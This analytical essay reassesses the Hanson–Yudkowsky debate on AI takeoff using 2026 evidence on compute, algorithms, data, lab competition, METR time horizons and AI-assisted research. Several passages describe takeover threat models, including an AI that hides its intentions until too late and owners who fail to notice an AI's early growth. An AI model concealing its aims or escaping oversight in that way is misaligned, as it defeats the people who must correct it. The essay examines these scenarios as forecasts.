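In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same case on X, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). McCandlish also clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later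 stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out on Less Wrong. A reply there noted that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Even so, 10²⁶ operations would take about three million years on a machine doing a trillion operations a second, far more than an ordinary desktop managed in 2008. Yudkowsky's estimate was for running a finished mind, which takes much less compute than training one, and people do run small language models on laptops. But his basement project would also have had to create the mind. Kaplan himself still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

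Hanson's 2011 remark about hardware explains the first years of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's does, though recent gains owe more to software than the 2023 scorecard suggests. That doesn't mean Yudkowsky was right about where the software gains would come from, because what researchers call algorithmic progress often includes better training data. Hanson also expected software to improve, but through many small additions rather than the few deep insights Yudkowsky expected.

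### A few large ideas or many small ones

The 2023 scorecard leaned towards Hanson here, partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. But a list of improvements doesn't show how much each one contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure those contributions, starting from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

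Researchers took a small modern model, replaced individual features with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the features they tested made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

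The team then compared two complete designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, is a network that reads text one step at a time. The Transformer, published in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain from a new method as *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) of compute to match what the old one does with *C*. A method that halves the compute needed at every scale has a constant *f*(*C*) = 2.

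The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In both designs, the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with exponent α for the LSTM and a larger exponent β for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal makes the advantage, *f*(*C*), proportional to *C* raised to the power 1 − α/β, which increases with the compute budget *C*. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times more efficient at a stricter one.

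Extending these curves to the budgets of 2023 gave the following results.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas account for most of the progress. By this estimate, the Transformer alone was worth more than eight of the twenty doublings that Hanson had thought far too few in 2008. The second change is a less convincing example of a deep insight, since it corrected a mistaken rule for dividing up a training budget.

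The estimate has serious weaknesses. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure assumes the curve continues for about another five orders of magnitude. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho called such an extrapolation heroic. The estimate also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data or many small improvements that nobody tested. If it all came from small improvements, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain.

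The result gives much less support to Yudkowsky's scenario of a project in a basement. Gundlach and colleagues found that, at 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress since the LSTM might amount to only about a twentyfold gain. A small team would have gained little from the Transformer and might not have recognised the idea as important, because the benefit shows up most clearly in large training runs. In 2011 Yudkowsky put the number of missing insights at about ten, though he also suggested that one or two important ones might let a project beat the world. The Transformer, the best example of such an insight so far, mainly helped organisations that could afford a lot of computers.

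Better data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of publicly available model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the newest made training 12 times more efficient, while the newest design made it only 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger copy of the web, and its makers used a trained filter to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

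This is the most direct test of content against architecture so far, and it favours Hanson. But the models were small, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han warned that careful selection of training text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. They also thought newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

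The two studies are compatible because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues started before the Transformer and did not test changes in data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Together, the studies suggest that one large change in architecture came first, and that much of the later improvement came from better content and many smaller refinements. Yudkowsky predicted roughly this order in 2011, but he expected a self-improving AI to make the refinements. So far, large communities of human researchers have made most of them.

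Neither study covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Patel and Han attributed many of the gains of the past two years to it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length before answering was equivalent to using ten times more training compute. That may be another large idea, but companies publish too little about this stage of training for outsiders to separate its parts.

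Researchers now argue about the same issues when they ask whether automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion. If the best ideas help only when more compute is available, AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips would make slower progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepted this but thought the effect was probably small. He reasoned that companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing budgets to inflate the measured progress.

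Hanson's argument about content also has a modern version. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. The paper concludes that data shortages would probably slow an intelligence explosion but are unlikely to stop one. Both conclusions rest largely on assumptions about what happens inside AI companies, and Davidson asked the companies to publish the measurements that would test his.

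## How the claims about local advantage and speed have fared

In a November 2008 post, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best of several competitors gets ahead of the rest. He wrote that gaps grow when competitors have unequal resources, when one win makes the next easier and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list after Hanson reworded a sentence about friendliness, and added several items, including what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own further work. Both men accepted these factors before deep learning took off, so the list is a reasonable guide for judging the claims about local advantage.

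### Sharing between AI systems

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AIs wouldn't trade what they had learned, because the projects of the day had incompatible designs and even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language." He expected the same barrier to keep improvements in one AI's source code from spreading to others. He made a slightly different claim in 2011, when he compared AI projects to species that don't exchange genes. He granted that projects imported published libraries, but he thought a project that relied on published work and its own code would be at far less of a disadvantage than a country that cut itself off from world trade. Hanson answered in both years that AI was still young, and that technologies start out in many styles and later settle on common standards.

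The 2023 scorecard favored Hanson on both learned content and algorithms. Designs did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on the Transformer. Developers routinely take a network trained for one purpose and build on it for another, and they can merge two image generators derived from the same model by averaging their parameters. An improvement to the Transformer would help with speech, images and text, so rivals in any of these fields could use it.

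Several readers disputed the verdict on learned content. One said that developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch and reuse nothing, as Yudkowsky's view predicts. Another thought two finished language models could learn from each other only if one trained on the other's output. A third replied that averaging works for language models too, if they share a starting point and the early part of their training. This reader also pointed out that hobbyists were already copying skills from GPT-4 into smaller open models by training them on text it had generated.

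Research on direct transfer is mixed. The standard method is *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* reports that distillation falls short at adding knowledge to a model without losing any, and proposes a more general method that works between nearly all pretrained models. In another experiment, researchers translated one model's internal states into a form a second model could receive. The translated states were a close match, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (1 is perfect), but they helped the second model no more than an ordinary written message or no message at all. When the researchers substituted them for the second model's own states, that model performed worse.

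That experiment fits Yudkowsky's remark about different languages fairly well. It gives little support to his conclusion about locality, though, because developers can also share by reading the same papers, collecting the same training text and training on answers from one another's models. Hanson was clearly right about algorithms. He was also right that learned content would spread, although it spreads mostly through people and written text.

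### Leaks and secrets

At Jane Street, an audience member suggested that researchers have good reasons to release partial results, which would make progress more gradual. Yudkowsky replied, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. Hanson thought secrecy was worthwhile for a technology with a strong and immediate military use. Otherwise, he expected a country to gain more by sharing its discoveries.

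The leading laboratories of 2026 behave more like Yudkowsky's institute, in that they publish little about how they train their best models and hold stronger models they haven't released. Yet this secrecy has not put any one laboratory far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the top, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only some months behind. Outsiders can compare only released models, so one laboratory's private lead could be larger.

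One result from October 2026 offers some evidence about the unreleased models. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before the model could have copied OpenAI's published proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

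This looks much more like Hanson's world of rivals with similar abilities than like a single project far ahead. But this is only one problem, and the results show only that both laboratories could solve it that month. Either might have been able to solve it earlier if it had tried. A ten-day lead is short at the speeds of 2026, but it would be very long for an AI thinking a million times faster than a person.

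Another member of the Jane Street audience pointed out that a single key idea leaks more easily than a vast body of linked knowledge. The Transformer, for example, spread at once because researchers at Google published it in 2017. Companies are better at hiding their training data mixtures and the details of their reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to give one project its lead, but such insights are the easiest to copy. Hanson expected most progress to come from accumulated content, which may be harder to copy than he allowed.

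### The basement

Yudkowsky said in the 2011 debate that he pictured the team in the basement as much like the small groups then trying to build general AI. He also planned for his own institute to be such a team, and in 2006 its website had asked for money to build a self-improving AI.

The leading AI projects of 2026 are enormous. Epoch AI estimated in September that the largest working AI data centre, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts for its computers, enough to run almost two million desktop machines at 500 watts each. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put the industry's investment for the year at about $600 billion. Computing power had also become harder to buy. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, and the supply of machines that print advanced chips was growing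 by only about 20% a year.

These figures are strong evidence against a tiny project winning before anyone notices it, but not against a very large project winning. Hanson himself listed unequal resources and the advantage of earlier wins among the things that widen gaps, and a company that earns more can buy more chips and train better models. Wiblin reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026. To show how extreme its recent growth was, he pointed out that if it continued, the company's revenue would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028. The revenue in May 2026 was less than 0.05% of world output, so no AI company was yet close to the kind of dominance that the two men debated.

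Large companies also depend on many others. Hanson had said that a winner's gains flow to its suppliers when competitors need one another's products, and the rising price of old chips is a clear example. An AI company in 2026 that cut itself off from chip makers, power companies and customers would not last long. Yudkowsky's comparison with a country outside world trade is much more accurate for ideas than for hardware.

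In Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario, a general AI had to solve protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its shape, before it could order proteins by email. A specialised system, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, got there first, predicting most protein shapes accurately in 2020. DeepMind later gave away the program and its predictions, and biologists around the world used them. The takeover in Yudkowsky's scenario did not follow. His AI would also have needed to design new proteins that did what it wanted, which is harder than predicting the shapes of existing ones, but he had presented folding as the obstacle.

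### How fast progress has been

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR works out how long a skilled person takes on each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Until mid-2024 they had doubled about every seven months.

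Something that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year but less than 5% in a week. Yudkowsky's definition of 1 December 2008 required a jump within weeks or hours that left everything else far behind, and nothing like that has happened. His looser version of 11 December allowed two years. Time horizons grew more than twentyfold in the twenty months to November 2026, but several laboratories contributed to that growth, and an AI that can do a day's programming is still far short of what he described.

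The shorter doubling time is still relevant to whether a takeoff would be local, because both men accepted at Jane Street that speed makes this more likely. If a rival is always six months behind, a shorter doubling time means it trails by a larger factor.

| Doubling time of ability | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the rate until mid-2024 | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months, the rate in November 2026 | 3.2 times |
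| 1 week, a possible foom | About 67 million times |

A delay that hardly matters at ordinary speeds would be decisive in a foom. Leaks would also have to become much faster to keep the laboratories close together.

METR's figures don't measure general ability. Wiblin pointed out that most of the tasks are clearly specified programming jobs whose results a computer can check, and that AI may be better at these than at anything else. METR times people who are new to each task, and an employee who knew the software well might need only a tenth as long. Success half the time is also a low standard. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its time horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

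A broader index from Epoch AI combines about forty tests in many fields. Progress on this index was steady from 2022 until September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, and then became two to three times faster. Other analyses of the data show a smaller change. People developed the new training method, so the faster progress is weak evidence for a machine that improves itself.

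### AI that helps to build AI

An audience member asked Hanson in 2011 whether self-improving software would change his mind. He replied that such software already existed and did "a lousy job of it." Steady progress at self-improvement wouldn't persuade him, because every team would have it. To persuade him, one team would need an insight that made its AI vastly better at improving itself than anyone else's. In his closing statement, Yudkowsky instead said that a chain reaction could not start while each project did only a small part of all the thinking that went into AI.

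By 2026 AI was doing part of that thinking. Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of its code, and AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. Yet in October 2026 DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

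The two statements can both be true. DeepMind's October report measured how fast its models were improving. Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion about why they were improving, but didn't estimate how much slower progress would have been otherwise. If each advance is harder to find than the last, help from AI could be important and still only keep the pace steady. The effect may also have grown in the weeks between the two statements.

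Hanson would have expected a steady pace, with people involved in most of the work, from his study of economies. That pace doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose argument was about an AI that could do the whole job. METR's programming results can't settle the disagreement either, because an AI might write nearly all the code long before it could choose the experiments. Programming is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what these companies' staff do.

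### The two men's later views

Yudkowsky changed his account of what would come before a foom. In 2021 he said he could now imagine developers scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. Abilities could therefore grow quickly well before any foom started, and he found it more plausible that the world would spend some time with AI at that level.

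In a written exchange that year with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky divided the process into a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, AI improves because developers use more computing power and better training, and he made no firm prediction about how fast this would go. In the fall, past the edge, the AI improves itself all the way to superintelligence. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be past the edge if it could think very fast, read its own code and test altered copies of itself. The weaker the system, the less sure he was. He also expected an AI close to taking over to hide its intentions, so that people might see nothing unusual until it was too late.

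On this account, all progress up to December 2026 may belong to the gradual phase before a sudden jump, and the central claim about the jump itself is still untested. But the revision leaves self-improvement with less to explain. In 2008 and 2011 it was supposed to explain how AI would get from modest beginnings to great power, and AI now looks able to cover much of that distance without it. The longer capable systems help to design their successors without a sudden jump, the more capable AI must have to be before a jump can begin.

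In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano complained that believers in a fast takeoff do not count such evidence against their view. In his view, the observations so far are compatible with a fast takeoff, which allows almost anything until just before the end, but a slow takeoff practically implies them. He expected the objection that no early evidence could then favour a fast takeoff, and answered that some views are like that. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random time between 0 and 1. If they start out equally credible, the world's survival to time ½ is compatible with both views but lowers Bob's chance of being right from a half to a third.

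Hanson restated his position in 2023, in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. He expected the economy to go through a transition within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, and the economy would then double every few months or faster instead of every fifteen years. Another transition might follow within a year or two. In 2008 he had forecast a faster transition and faster growth after it. World growth has not yet changed in this way, so his main forecast is as untested as Yudkowsky's.

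Hanson also listed three things a foom would require besides a powerful innovation. The AI's owner would have to keep rivals from using the innovation while the explosion lasted, the system would have to manage its vast internal organisation, and it would have to be an agent with plans of its own rather than a tool. His critic answered that a superintelligence could solve its organisational problems and build an economy from scratch. A commenter replied that the AI's later superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. That is a strong reply to the basement story, but it is weaker if the owners notice the growth and decide to continue. Hanson's third requirement has become easier to meet since 2023, because companies now sell AI agents that carry out long projects without supervision.

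### A different kind of AI

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made the most determined recent defence of the basement scenario. He accepted that most of his colleagues thought events had refuted it or made it very unlikely, but he argued that language models are the wrong kind of AI to judge it by. He thought their abilities came almost entirely from imitating human text, which brings quick progress but only up to the limit of what people already know.

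Byrnes expected a later kind of AI to learn more like the human brain. Like Yudkowsky in 2011, he cited the genome and chimpanzees as evidence that the brain's method must be fairly simple. He thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was more or less one uniform learning system, and that people had invented farming, science and computers with that one design. He argued that a few researchers working with small experimental models might discover the method, and that a single gaming chip might then train and run a mind at human level and speed. Such an AI could learn any job by itself, so nobody would have to spend years adapting it to each industry.

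The ceiling is the weakest part of Byrnes's case. Reinforcement learning can use any problem whose answer a computer can check, even if nobody knows the answer beforehand, and the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis were new to everyone. Some work is harder to check, though, and Byrnes could still point to tasks such as founding and running a large company.

His estimate of the hardware is also very optimistic. A reader of his essay estimated that a person's brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A gaming chip doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 95 years to do that many, so a small team would need many more chips or a method that needs less computation. But the reader also estimated that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. If Byrnes is right about the method, a fairly small group could afford to try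 it.

Christiano's followers would object that if such a powerful method existed, someone would probably have found a weaker version first, and companies would have noticed it and invested in it. Byrnes granted that sudden breakthroughs are rare where a lot of money can be made. But he listed a few inventions that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases are poor evidence about a field that receives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. The chain reaction is a better example, because the reaction stays very small in a pile just below the critical point but keeps growing in one just above it.
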